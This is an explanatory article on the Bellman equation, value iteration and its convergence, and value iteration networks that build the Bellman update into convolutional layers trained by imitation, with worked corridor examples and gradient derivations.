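# Value iteration inside neural networks: the Bellman equation and learned planning

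## What is the Bellman equation, and why does value iteration find the best plan?

Value iteration is a method for computing the best way to act in a problem with many steps, such as crossing a map by the shortest route or deciding when to service a machine. It gives every possible situation a number that estimates how much reward can still be earned from there, and corrects all the numbers together by repeating one small calculation. That calculation comes from the Bellman equation, which the American mathematician Richard Bellman developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. A value iteration network (VIN) is a neural network with a fixed number of these calculations built in as layers. Training adjusts the decision problem inside the network until the resulting plans match examples of good behaviour.

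Much of what a network that runs value iteration can do follows from the classical method, which involves no learning. The two most important factors are how quickly the value estimates converge and how much worse the result is if iteration stops before then.

### States, actions and rewards

The setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, rewards, transition probabilities and a discount factor (explained in the next paragraphs). Taking action a in state s gives a numerical reward R(s, a) and leads to state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A robot's position on a grid is enough to define the state if how the robot got there doesn't affect how it moves next. If a low battery slows the robot down, the state must also include the battery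 level, which multiplies the number of states. A state made of d yes-or-no features has 2^d possible settings, and Bellman called this growth the curse of dimensionality.

The discount factor, written γ, is a number below 1 by which a reward is multiplied for each step it lies in the future. A run through the process that yields rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on has the discounted total

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

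Discounting keeps this sum finite. If no reward exceeds 1, the total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Discounting also limits how far ahead a planner needs to look. Under the same condition, the rewards after the first H steps add at most γ^H/(1 − γ), so with γ = 0.99, all the rewards after step 917 add less than 0.01 to the total. *Introductions*, the opening lecture of a University of Alberta course on reinforcement learning theory, acknowledges that the discounted total may not capture what matters in a decision problem. The course uses it because the mathematics is simple and many of the results carry over to other objectives.

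A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value of a state under a policy π, written V^π(s), is the expected discounted total reward from starting in s and following π. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same expectation when the first action is a and the policy π is followed afterwards. V∗(s) and Q∗(s, a) are the highest values that any policy can reach, and a policy is optimal if it reaches V∗ in every state. Murphy (2024), in the book-length survey *Reinforcement Learning*, notes that every finite MDP has at least one optimal policy with no randomness. Planning can therefore search for a table that lists one action per state.

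### The Bellman equation

The definition of value involves an endless sum over all possible futures, and no one can compute it by listing them. The way out is to take the first reward aside and put the rest in brackets:

r₀ + γ(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)

The bracket is again a discounted total, the one that starts from the next state. By the Markov assumption its expected size depends only on which state that is, so it equals V^π(s′). Averaging over the possible next states gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy:

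V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

The sum runs over all next states s′. If the policy picks its actions at random, the right-hand side is also averaged over those actions. Each state gives one linear equation and one unknown, so the system can be solved with ordinary algebra.

The best policy needs one more step. Suppose that V∗ is already known for every state that might come next. Whatever action a one takes now, nothing that happens afterwards can be worth more than V∗(s′) on arrival in s′, and acting well from there attains exactly that. The only decision left is the first one, and its best choice is the action with the largest sum of immediate reward and discounted next value:

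V∗(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V∗(s′) ]

The expression in square brackets is Q∗(s, a), so V∗(s) is the largest of the action values in s. Once Q∗ is known, the optimal policy is to take an action with the largest Q∗ in each state, which is called acting greedily. Jamieson states in a course on statistical reinforcement learning at the University of Washington that Q∗ is the only table of action values that satisfies the Bellman equation, so solving an equation about single steps is enough to find the best behaviour over an unlimited future.

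Bellman called the underlying idea the principle of optimality. As Bellman (1957), in *Dynamic Programming*, formulated it, the decisions that remain after the first one must themselves form an optimal policy for the state to which the first one led. The equation for a process with chance in it appears in a short RAND paper of April the same year, in which Bellman (1957), in *A Markovian Decision Process*, studied the recursion

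f_N(i) = max over q of [ b_i(q) + Σ a_ij(q) f_{N−1}(j) ]

In this notation i and j are states, q is a decision, b is the immediate return, a is the transition probability, and f_N(i) is the best total over N stages. The recursion arose from the problem of running a machine that wears out, where the owner must choose at each stage whether to inspect it, replace parts or carry on. The recursion has no discount factor, so the totals grow without limit. Bellman proved that, for processes in which every state can follow every other with some minimum probability, f_N(i) stays within a constant distance of N·r for a single number r. As the totals grow, the best decisions settle into a steady policy.

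### Value iteration and its speed

The maximum in the optimal equation rules out solving it by linear algebra. Value iteration turns the equation into an instruction instead. Start with any guess V₀, for instance zero everywhere, put the guess into the right-hand side, and take the result as the next guess:

Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) Vₖ(s′) ]

Doing this once for all states is one Bellman update. If V₀ is zero, V₁ holds the best reward obtainable in one step, V₂ the best discounted total over two steps, and V_K the best over K steps. The number of updates is therefore the number of steps the plan looks ahead, which is why papers on planning networks call K the planning depth.

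The proof that the guesses approach V∗ depends on how the update changes the distance between two value functions, U and V. This distance, d, is the largest absolute difference between their values in any state. When we apply the update to both functions, the two square brackets for a given state and action contain the same reward, which cancels when we subtract one from the other. This leaves γ times a weighted average of the differences U(s′) − V(s′). Each difference lies between −d and d, and the weights are probabilities that add up to 1, so the two brackets differ by at most γd.

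Taking the maximum over actions preserves this bound. Let a be the best action according to U. The updated value of U is the bracket for a, which exceeds V's bracket for a by at most γd. V's bracket for a is no larger than the updated value of V, which is the maximum over all actions. So the update of U exceeds the update of V by at most γd. Swapping U and V gives the same bound in the other direction, so the two value functions are at most γd apart after one update. Mathematicians call an operation with this property a contraction.

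Everything else follows quickly. V∗ satisfies the Bellman equation, so an update leaves it where it is. Taking V∗ as one of the two functions, each update multiplies the error of the current guess by γ or less, and after K updates

largest error of V_K ≤ γ^K × largest error of V₀

The Bellman equation has only one solution. If there were two, an update would leave both unchanged, and so would leave the distance between them unchanged, but an update always shrinks the distance between two different guesses. Value iteration therefore approaches the same solution from any starting guess.

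The speed depends heavily on γ. With γ = 0.9, cutting the error a hundredfold takes 44 updates. With γ = 0.99 it takes about 458, since 0.99^458 is roughly 0.01, and with γ = 0.999 it takes about 4,600. The number of states affects how much work each update requires, but not this count.

A good starting guess reduces the number of updates only slightly. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, all true values lie between 0 and 1/(1 − γ). *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Mortensen and Talebi, 2026) starts from the midpoint of that range, which halves the worst possible initial error. At γ = 0.99, this reduces the number of updates needed to guarantee an accuracy of 0.01 from 917 to 848. The paper also shows that the contraction still holds when a cautious planner replaces the expected next value with a measure that marks down uncertain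 outcomes.

In practice V∗ is unknown, so no one can measure the error directly, but the size of the last change gives a bound on it. If an update changes no value by more than δ, the values before the update were off by at most δ/(1 − γ). This again follows from the contraction, because the distance to V∗ before the update is at most δ plus the distance after it, and the distance after is at most γ times the distance before. With γ = 0.99, values that change by only 0.001 can still be off by as much as 0.1.

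### A corridor of five cells

In a simple example, an agent moves left or right along a row of five cells, numbered 1 to 5. Every move succeeds, except that going left from cell 1 leaves the agent in place. Entering cell 5 gives a reward of 1 and ends the run, so cell 5 has value 0. All other moves give a reward of 0, and γ = 0.9.

Value iteration starts with every cell's value at 0. In the first update, going right from cell 4 is worth 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 1 and going left is worth 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0, so the cell's value becomes 1. The other cells stay at 0 because their moves earn no reward and lead only to cells with value 0. In the second update, going right from cell 3 is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, because cell 4 now has the value 1. The third update gives cell 2 the value 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the fourth gives cell 1 the value 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, after which further updates don't change the values.

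| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After update 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| After update 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.81 |
| After update 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.729 |
| After update 4 | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |

The goal's influence moves back only one cell per update because each update looks one step ahead. A cell 20 moves from the goal keeps the value 0 through the first 19 updates, which matters for a network whose number of updates is fixed in advance. The last column also shows that the general bound is tight, since the error shrinks by exactly the factor 0.9 with each update until the fourth reaches the end of the corridor and the error drops to zero.

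The values become exact this suddenly only if moves always succeed. Suppose a move to the right works only four times in five and otherwise leaves the agent in place. The value of cell 4 then rises to 0.8, 0.944 and 0.970, approaching its true value of about 0.976 but never reaching it, because the move may fail any number of times before it works.

The corridor also shows what γ does. Murphy uses a similar one, closed at both ends, to compare settings. With γ = 0, only cell 4 has any value, so in the other cells no direction is better than another. With γ = 1, all four cells are worth 1, but so is every action in them, including a step to the left, because the goal can always be reached later. The values therefore don't favour reaching the goal sooner. The convergence proof also fails with γ = 1. For example, a guess of 5 in all four cells satisfies the Bellman equation, so value iteration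 started there would stay there. A discount factor strictly between 0 and 1 makes shorter routes worth more.

When every move in a maze has a certain outcome, Dijkstra's algorithm, the standard method for shortest paths, reaches the same answer faster. It settles the cells one by one in order of their distance from the goal and does not keep revisiting all of them. Georgiev, Timperi and colleagues (2026), in *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning*, describe it as an efficient version of value iteration. On one of their grid problems, it ran more than 20 times as fast as value iteration, including the time each method spent exploring the grid. Value iteration extends more easily to moves with uncertain outcomes. It also performs the same operation in every cell on every pass, which lets it take the form of network layers.

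### Acting on values that are still wrong

A planner that stops after K updates acts greedily on values that contain errors. Could small errors lead to a disastrous policy? In 1994 Singh and Yee, in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, showed that they cannot, by sharpening an earlier result of the control theorist Dimitri Bertsekas. If the values are wrong by at most ε in every state, the greedy policy falls short of the optimal one by at most

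2γε/(1 − γ)

To prove the bound, take any state and let a be the best action there and b the one that looks best under the faulty values. Replacing the faulty values with the true ones changes the estimated value of each action by at most γε. Since b looked at least as good as a, its true action value is at most 2γε below that of a. The policy can lose this much at every step. Let L be the largest shortfall, over all states, of the policy's value from the optimal value. In the state where it occurs, this shortfall is the loss from the current choice, at most 2γε, plus the discounted shortfall from the next state on, at most γL. So L ≤ 2γε + γL, which gives L ≤ 2γε/(1 − γ).

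The factor in front of ε is 18 when γ = 0.9 and 198 when γ = 0.99, so the guarantee is weak when γ is close to 1. The actual loss is usually smaller, and the first step of the proof explains part of the reason. A greedy planner can choose a suboptimal action only if that action's true value is within 2γε of the best action's. In an MDP with finitely many states and actions, there is a smallest gap in true value between the best actions and the rest. Once 2γε is smaller than this gap, the greedy policy is exactly optimal, even though the values may keep approaching V∗ forever.

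In the corridor, the two actions are closest in value in cell 1. Going right is worth 0.729 there, and going left is worth 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656 because it wastes one step. The argument guarantees the correct choice once the error is below about 0.04, but the policy is already correct in all four cells after three updates, when the value of cell 1 is still 0 and the error is 0.729. It is correct in cell 1 because the action there depends on the value of the neighbouring cell, which has just become positive.

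An error shared by all states does not affect the choice of action. Adding the same constant c to every state's value raises the value of every action by γc, so the ranking of the actions stays the same. Suppose a machine has two settings, one that pays 1 at every step and one that pays nothing, and γ = 0.99. Its true value is 100, and after 458 updates from zero the estimate is still about 1 too low. But the greedy choice between the settings is correct from the start. Bellman's undiscounted process of 1957 is the extreme case, because its values rise forever while its policy stops changing.

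Singh and Yee warn that a policy can lose little discounted reward and still be far from succeeding at the task. In a corridor of 30 cells with γ = 0.5, the first cell is worth 0.5^28, less than a hundred-millionth, so a policy that never leaves that cell loses almost no discounted reward even though it never reaches the goal. Georgiev and colleagues derive conditions under which even the optimal discounted plan fails to reach the goal. Suppose each step of waiting carries a penalty of 1 and crossing a bridge carries a one-time penalty of 20. With γ = 0.9, the total discounted penalty for waiting forever is only 10, so the optimal plan is never to cross. The success rate, the share of test tasks in which the chosen actions reach the goal, is therefore a more informative measure of a route planner than discounted value, but the convergence theorem gives no direct guarantee about it.

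### Networks and how people train them

Value iteration requires the states, rewards and transition probabilities, but a robot with a camera has only an image. Putting value iteration inside a neural network is a way to learn the missing parts.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them and usually applies a simple operation to the results, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. Its output is the next layer's input. Two consecutive layers can share the same weights, so the network performs the same operation twice.

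A convolution is a layer for images and other grids. It uses a small array of weights, often three by three. With an array of that size, the layer computes each output value by multiplying a cell and its eight neighbours by the nine weights and adding up the results. It uses the same weights across the whole grid, so it responds to a pattern the same way wherever it occurs, and the number of weights does not grow with the size of the image. A layer can apply several arrays, each producing its own output grid, called a channel.

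Training starts from a loss, a number that measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent uses it to move every weight a small distance in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this over many examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient by applying the chain rule of calculus from the last layer back to the first. In its ordinary form it needs the intermediate results of every layer, so its memory use grows with the number of layers. Unlike value iteration, gradient descent is not generally guaranteed to find the best solution.

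In imitation learning, the desired outputs come from an expert. For route planning, the expert can be a shortest-path program that solves thousands of maps, and the training data pair each map and position with the program's move. Training raises the probability that the network gives to the expert's action, and it requires no rewards. However, the data cover only situations that the expert reached, so a network that makes one wrong move may end up in a situation unlike any example and make more wrong moves.

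Reinforcement learning does not need an expert. The network acts, in the world or in a simulation, and training makes actions more likely if they led to more reward. Some of these methods, such as Q-learning, use the Bellman equation directly. Q-learning keeps an estimate of each action value. After each step, it moves the estimate for that state and action towards the observed reward plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. It uses the one next state that occurred instead of summing over all possible next states, which would require the transition probabilities. This takes many trials. In a task like the corridor, where the only reward lies at the end, an untrained network has to reach the goal by chance before there is anything to learn from.

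## How does value iteration become layers of a neural network?

On a grid, a Bellman update and a convolutional layer do almost the same arithmetic. Both compute a new number for each cell from weighted sums over the cells around it. *Value Iteration Networks* (Tamar, Wu and colleagues, 2016) uses this similarity to build value iteration into a network as a stack of ordinary layers. Training sets the numbers that take the place of the transition probabilities and rewards, so nobody has to supply either.

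### The Bellman update as a convolution

The update for a state s contains the sum γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) over all next states. A map of 16 by 16 cells has 256 states, so the probabilities for a single action fill a table of 256 × 256 = 65,536 numbers. In one step an agent can move no further than a neighbouring cell, so each row has at most nine nonzero entries, one for the cell itself and eight for its neighbours. Away from walls and edges, an action has the same effect in every cell, so the same nine numbers recur in each row. Each action therefore needs only one three-by-three array, called the transition kernel. Convolving the values with this kernel gives the sum for every cell at once.

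Each action has its own kernel, which produces a channel containing that action's value in every cell. The layer then takes the maximum over actions by keeping the largest value across the channels in each cell. This leaves the grid at full size, whereas image networks usually take maxima over neighbouring pixels, which shrinks the image.

In full, update number k is

Qₖ(a, i, j) = Σ over u, v of [ W_R(a, u, v) · r(i + u, j + v) + W_V(a, u, v) · Vₖ₋₁(i + u, j + v) ]

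Vₖ(i, j) = max over a of Qₖ(a, i, j)

Here i and j are the row and column of the cell being updated, and a is the channel index. The offsets u and v each run from −1 to 1 and pick out a neighbour, or the cell itself when both are 0. The count k runs from 1 to the planning depth K, and V₀ is zero everywhere. The reward map r assigns one number to each cell. The transition kernel W_V replaces γ times the transition probabilities, and W_R weights the reward in each neighbouring cell for each action.

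Tamar and colleagues stack the reward map and the values as two channels of one input, which gives the same sum. Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018), in *Value Propagation Networks*, write the two kernels separately and point out that the reward kernel can make the reward for a move depend on the cell it starts from and the cell it reaches. *QMDP-Net* (2017), a related planner for agents that are unsure of their position, applies the convolution only to the values. It then adds a separate reward map for each action, so the reward for a move can take any value in any cell.

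The convolutional form is also fast, because a computer can work on all cells at once. Shankar, Dwivedy and Guha (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning via Recurrent Convolutional Neural Networks*, measured a speed-up per update of 1,700 to 5,100 times over a regular Python implementation of value iteration.

### Two layers by hand

The five-cell corridor is one-dimensional, so each kernel has three weights, for the left neighbour, the cell itself and the right neighbour. With γ = 0.9, the transition kernel is (0.9, 0, 0) for going left and (0, 0, 0.9) for going right. The reward map is 1 in cell 5 and 0 elsewhere. The reward kernels, (1, 0, 0) for left and (0, 0, 1) for right, select the reward of the cell the agent enters. The convolution uses zeros for positions beyond the ends of the corridor.

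| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Layer 1, "left" channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 1, "right" channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 1, maximum | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, "left" channel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Layer 2, "right" channel | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Layer 2, maximum | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |

In layer 1 all the old values are 0, so only the reward kernels contribute, and cell 4 receives the reward of 1 from its right neighbour. In layer 2 the transition kernels contribute too, and cell 3 receives 0.9 times the value that cell 4 had after layer 1. Cells 1 to 4 now hold the same values that true value iteration gives after two updates.

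Cell 5's true value is 0 because the run ends there, but the "left" kernel treats it like any other cell and gives it 0.9 × 1 for stepping back to cell 4. In layer 3 this error raises cell 4's value to 1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 1.81. The layers are solving a different problem, in which the agent can leave the goal and enter it again for another reward. With enough layers the five values approach 3.84, 4.26, 4.74, 5.26 and 4.74, far from the true 0.729, 0.81, 0.9, 1 and 0. Going right is still the best choice in cells 1 to 4 in both problems, so the layers produce the correct plan.

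Changing the reward kernels also corrects the values. If both kernels have a weight of −0.9 on the cell itself, leaving cell 5 carries a penalty of 0.9. This cancels the credit for stepping back, and the values converge to the true ones in all five cells. The other cells' rewards don't change because their entries in the reward map are 0.

### From a map to an action

The corridor example used kernels written by someone who knew its rules, but a VIN has to work out its own kernels and rewards from an observation such as an image. Tamar and colleagues call the result a second MDP, which the network builds internally and plans on. The states, actions, rewards and transitions of this latent MDP need not match the real ones. The design assumes that the best plan in some latent MDP contains useful information about the best actions in the real task.

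The designer first chooses the latent states. For maps with random obstacles, Tamar and colleagues use one state per cell. The obstacles enter only through the reward map, because a state that recorded which of 256 cells are blocked would have 2^256 possible settings. Some tasks need a latent MDP that matches the real task less closely. In one, the agent pushes a particle with mass and inertia between obstacles, and the latent MDP is a coarse 16-by-16 grid that ignores velocity. A car cannot move sideways, so its state must include its heading as well as its position. Rehder, Naumann and colleagues (2017), in *Cooperative Motion Planning for Non-Holonomic Agents with Value Iteration Networks*, use 15 × 5 positions with eight headings each, for 600 states, and a separate kernel for each of four actions at each heading.

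For an obstacle map, the input is two grids of zeros and ones, one marking the obstacles and the other the goal, plus the agent's coordinates. A small network with two convolutional layers turns the grids into the reward map. The first layer has 150 kernels, each 3 × 3, and the second merges the resulting 150 channels into one. The designer chooses the size of this network. For photographs of Mars taken from orbit, Tamar and colleagues added two layers that reduce 128 × 128 pixels to a 16 × 16 grid. The network learns the rewards without labels marking cells as good or bad. After training on obstacle maps, the reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else.

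The reward map then passes through K planning layers. The designer sets the kernel size, the number of channels and K. Tamar and colleagues used three-by-three kernels and ten channels, although the real task has eight moves. They set K to 10, 20 and 36 for maps 8, 16 and 28 cells wide. As the corridor showed, K has to be at least the number of steps from the agent to the goal, so setting K in proportion to the map's width works only if the routes do not wind too much. Wider kernels carry values further per layer, but Lee, Parisotto and colleagues found in *Gated Path Planning Networks* (2018) that VINs generally did worse with kernels more than five cells wide.

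The edge of the map also needs special handling. If every step carries a small penalty, cells far from the goal can have negative values. The zeros that a convolution reads outside the map are then higher than those values, which makes leaving the map look better than staying on it. Surrounding the map with obstacles is one way to prevent this.

The reward map and the planning layers don't use the agent's position, so a single pass computes action values for every cell, and the same plan works from any starting point on the map. The network then selects the ten action values at the agent's cell. Tamar and colleagues call this attention, the usual term for a network's selection of the inputs that matter for one output. Ignoring the other cells loses nothing in principle, because the best action in a state depends only on that state's action values. In the particle task, where the output is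 a force rather than a move to a neighbouring cell, the network instead uses a five-by-five patch of values around the particle.

A final layer converts the ten action values q₁ to q₁₀ into one score z for each of the eight real moves, each score being a weighted sum of the ten. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of move b = exp(z_b) / (sum of exp(z_c) over all moves c)

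Imitation learning then raises the probability of the expert's move. The training data contained 5,000 maps with seven shortest paths on each. The final layer learns which channels correspond to which moves, because the procedure does not tie channels to directions in advance. Several channels may contribute to the same move.

### Weight sharing and the older maze networks

Excluding constant offsets, this design has 4,050 weights in the reward network, 180 in the planning layers and 80 in the final layer. The planning layers have so few weights because all K layers use the same kernels at every cell. The Bellman equation justifies sharing weights between layers, because value iteration repeats the same calculation at every update.

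With separate weights in each of 20 layers, the planning part would have 3,600 weights. Such a network can represent everything the shared version can, but Tamar and colleagues found that it learned less well. On 16-by-16 maps, with a fifth of the training data, its success rate was 91.9%, compared with 98.2% for shared weights. With all the data, the gap narrowed to 95.6% against 99.3%. With shared weights, a designer can also add layers after training for maps with longer routes, although the learned weights may not work well at the new depth.

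A network that repeatedly applies the same layer to its own output is recurrent. Lee and colleagues describe a VIN as a recurrent network that keeps a single number per cell from one step to the next and uses a maximum over channels instead of a standard non-linear function.

Recurrent networks for mazes are about twenty years older than the VIN. In the 1990s, Pang and Werbos's *Neural Network Design for J Function Approximation in Dynamic Programming* trained a network with a group of five neurons for each square of a maze. All groups had the same weights and exchanged signals with their four neighbours over 20 iterations. The output for each square was the length of the shortest path to the goal. Pang and Werbos expected a recurrent structure to suit the task because the Bellman equation relates neighbouring states. They made the groups identical because shifting the whole maze by one square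 shifts the answer with it. To make this symmetry exact, they joined opposite edges of the grid and put walls around the maze.

That experiment used a single maze, so it did not test whether the network could solve new ones. Wunsch and Marks (2000), in *The Cellular Simultaneous Recurrent Network Adaptive Critic Design for the Generalized Maze*, then showed that a simple formula gives a solution for this kind of network without training. Ilin, Kozma and Werbos (2007), in *Beyond Feedforward Models Trained by Backpropagation*, went back to training, using 30 small mazes and testing on ten others. They replaced gradient descent with an extended Kalman filter, which also tracks the uncertainty of each weight. On the unseen mazes, 75 to 80% of the directions implied by the network's path lengths were correct, while a version trained by backpropagation stayed near 50%, which they give as chance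 level. Tamar and colleagues credit a companion paper by the same three researchers with exploring the connection between planning algorithms and recurrent networks.

These networks learned from the correct path length for every square, so someone had to solve each training maze completely beforehand. Their neurons were also general-purpose, so the networks had to learn to approximate the maximum in the Bellman equation. A VIN has the maximum built in and can learn from observed actions alone.

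### Where a VIN departs from value iteration

With suitable weights, the planning layers carry out value iteration exactly. Rehder and colleagues write their kernels by hand and obtain optimal plans for the costs they specify. Training adjusts the weights to reproduce the expert's actions, and the resulting weights may differ greatly from any that value iteration would use.

The most restrictive departure is using one kernel per action for all cells. Such a kernel cannot represent that a wall blocks a move or, as the corridor showed, that the run ends at the goal. In the latent MDP, an agent can walk through a wall and incur a penalty, so convergence guarantees at most the best plan for this altered problem. A large enough penalty makes every sensible plan go around the wall, but no theorem guarantees that training will find one. Nardelli and colleagues note that a penalty learned on small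 maps can be too low on larger ones, where detours are longer. *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (2024), a thesis on learned navigation, attributes inaccurate values in VINs to this difficulty, and later designs let the kernel vary by cell. The advantage of a shared kernel is that the network has only nine transition weights per action to learn, and it learns them from every cell of every training map.

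The weights in the kernels also need not be probabilities. In value iteration, the weights for an action are never negative and add up to γ, which is why each update shrinks the distance between two value functions. In a VIN, they can be any numbers. Suppose we add up the absolute values of the weights in W_V for each action and take the largest sum. By the same argument as before, a layer multiplies the distance by at most that sum. If training keeps it below 1, the values still converge to a single limit, even if some weights are negative and so can't be probabilities. If it is above 1, convergence is no longer guaranteed. With 1.1 in place of 0.9 in the corridor's kernels, an error in the values can grow about 31-fold over 36 layers. The advantage of unrestricted weights is that gradient descent can adjust each one freely, and with them the discounting, which has no separate setting. Shankar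 and colleagues instead add penalties that push the weights towards lying between 0 and 1 and adding up to 1.

Classical value iteration stops when the values hardly change. A VIN runs K layers on every map without checking whether the values have settled, so the designer has to choose a K large enough for the longest route. Training can partly make up for this because the loss depends on the actions produced after exactly K layers. The values only have to rank the moves correctly at that point, which, as in the corridor, can happen well before they converge. Fixing the number of layers also makes the amount of computation per decision predictable and gives backpropagation a fixed sequence of operations.

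The last difference from standard value iteration is that the reward map is learned. The bounds on how far a greedy policy falls short assume correct rewards, and learned rewards are not guaranteed to be correct. The expert's actions do not determine a unique reward map, because doubling every entry doubles all the values, and halving the final layer's weights then restores the same action probabilities. A value of 5 in a trained VIN therefore has no fixed meaning in steps or real reward, although the pattern of high and low cells can still show what the plan avoids. This freedom lets the network start from raw images without labelled obstacles. It also lets the reward map compensate for the shared kernels, as the exit cost did in cell 5.

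### Fitting a model first

The more traditional approach first trains a model to predict what each action will do, then runs a planner on the finished model. Shankar and colleagues do this with much the same convolutional layers as a VIN. A simulated robot moves at random, and one network learns transition kernels that predict its next position. A second network learns the rewards from an expert's actions. Value iteration then uses the kernels and rewards to plan. When the robot could observe its position only imprecisely, plans made with the learned kernels agreed with plans made with the true ones on 95.6% of actions. Unlike a VIN's kernels, these are trained to estimate real probabilities, so people can check them against the robot's behaviour and reuse them when the goal changes.

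The weakness of this approach is that the model is trained without regard to the plan. Suppose a model classifies 99% of the cells on a map correctly but mistakes one cell of a long wall for a gap. A shortest-path planner will send the agent to that cell. The same error in a far corner would do no harm, but both errors reduce the model's accuracy equally. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes the general problem. The model is trained to maximise the likelihood of the observed data, which does not necessarily lead to good control. Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021), in *Mismatched No More*, add that an agent may seek out the few states in which an otherwise accurate model is wrong. A survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, reports that predictive accuracy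 often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

A VIN avoids this mismatch by training the reward map and the kernels on the actions that come out of the plan. Training ignores errors that change no action but heavily penalizes errors that lead the agent into a wall, if the training maps contain such cases. The drawback is that the model is fitted to one kind of decision. Separate training can still work better if good labels exist. On the Mars images, a planner that used a separately trained obstacle detector succeeded more often than the VIN, 90.3% against 84.8%, but the detector had learned from elevation data that the VIN never received.

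Designers can also mix the two approaches. *Model-Based Imitation Learning For Monocular Vision-Based Navigation* (2026) holds fixed a model of clearance, the free space around a robot, while training a second network to give a planner its settings and initial guess. The training signal for the second network passes back through the planner, as it does in a VIN.

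## How are gradients computed through the planning steps?

Training a VIN by gradient descent requires the derivative of the loss with respect to each entry of the reward map and each kernel weight. A change in any of these passes through up to K planning layers before it reaches the action values at the agent's cell. The layers mostly compute weighted sums, and the derivative of a weighted sum with respect to an input is that input's weight. The only other operation is the maximum over actions.

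### The gradient of a maximum

Suppose the two actions in a cell have values 5 and 3, so the cell's value is the maximum, 5. Raising the 5 slightly raises the cell's value by the same amount, while changing the 3 slightly has no effect. The derivative of the maximum is therefore 1 for the highest-valued action and 0 for every other action. Backpropagation sends each cell's whole gradient to the action with the highest value in that cell.

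If both actions are worth 5, the maximum has no derivative, because raising either value raises the maximum but lowering only one leaves it at 5. Software handles such ties by either sending the whole gradient to one of the tied actions or dividing it equally among them. When two routes around an obstacle are equally good, this choice determines which route's cells receive a gradient. It rarely matters for long, since the next weight update usually breaks the tie.

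A more persistent problem is that a route slightly worse than the best one receives no gradient through the maximum, even if a modest change to the rewards would make it the best. The final layer of a VIN reduces this problem because it takes all ten action values at the agent's cell as input, so every action there can receive a gradient from the last update. In earlier updates, the maximum still passes gradients only to the action with the highest value.

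Gradients can pass through the value of the best action, but not through the choice of action. A small change to the weights normally leaves the best action the same, so the derivative of the choice is zero and training can't use it to adjust the weights. A VIN therefore turns its action values into probabilities, which change smoothly, instead of outputting only the best action.

### Discounted visit counts

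With enough planning layers, the derivative of the values with respect to the rewards has a simple form. Let r(s) be the reward for the best action in state s, and let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent always takes the best action. The optimal values satisfy

V = r + γPV

If there are no ties, a small change in the rewards leaves the best actions as they are, so P stays constant. Moving the values to one side gives (I − γP)V = r, where I is the identity matrix, and therefore

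V = (I − γP)^−1 r

The matrix (I − γP)^−1 is the derivative of the values with respect to the rewards. To see what its entries mean, we can write it as a series:

(I − γP)^−1 = I + γP + γ²P² + γ³P³ + …

The entry of P^t in row s and column s′ is the probability that an agent starting in s is in s′ after t steps. The series Σ γ^t P^t therefore gives the expected number of visits to s′, with a visit after t steps weighted by γ^t. A reward affects a state's value only if the best plan from that state can collect it, and the effect is larger if the plan collects it sooner or more often.

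In the five-cell corridor with γ = 0.9, the best plan always moves right. The table shows how much each cell's value rises per unit of reward added to a move.

| | Move from cell 1 | Move from cell 2 | Move from cell 3 | Move from cell 4 (into the goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of cell 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.729 |
| Value of cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Value of cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
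| Value of cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first cell's value changes by 0.9³ = 0.729 per unit of goal reward, because the agent takes three steps before the rewarded move. If each move succeeds with probability 0.8, an agent in cell 4 may have to try repeatedly, and the expected discounted number of attempts is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.2) = 1.22. Cell 4's value therefore changes by 0.8 × 1.22 = 0.976 per unit of goal reward.

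The same counts give the gradient for the kernels. A kernel weight multiplies a neighbour's value every time the plan uses that action, so its derivative is the sum, over all cells where the action wins, of the visit count times the neighbour's value. If cell 5's value stays at 0, the derivative of cell 1's value with respect to the weight for moving right is

1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 0 = 2.43

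A direct calculation gives the same result. If the weight is w, the value of cell 1 is w³, and the derivative of w³ at w = 0.9 is 3 × 0.81 = 2.43. In a trained VIN, the kernel weights replace γP. These weights need not be probabilities, so the entries are no longer strictly visit counts, but the calculation is the same.

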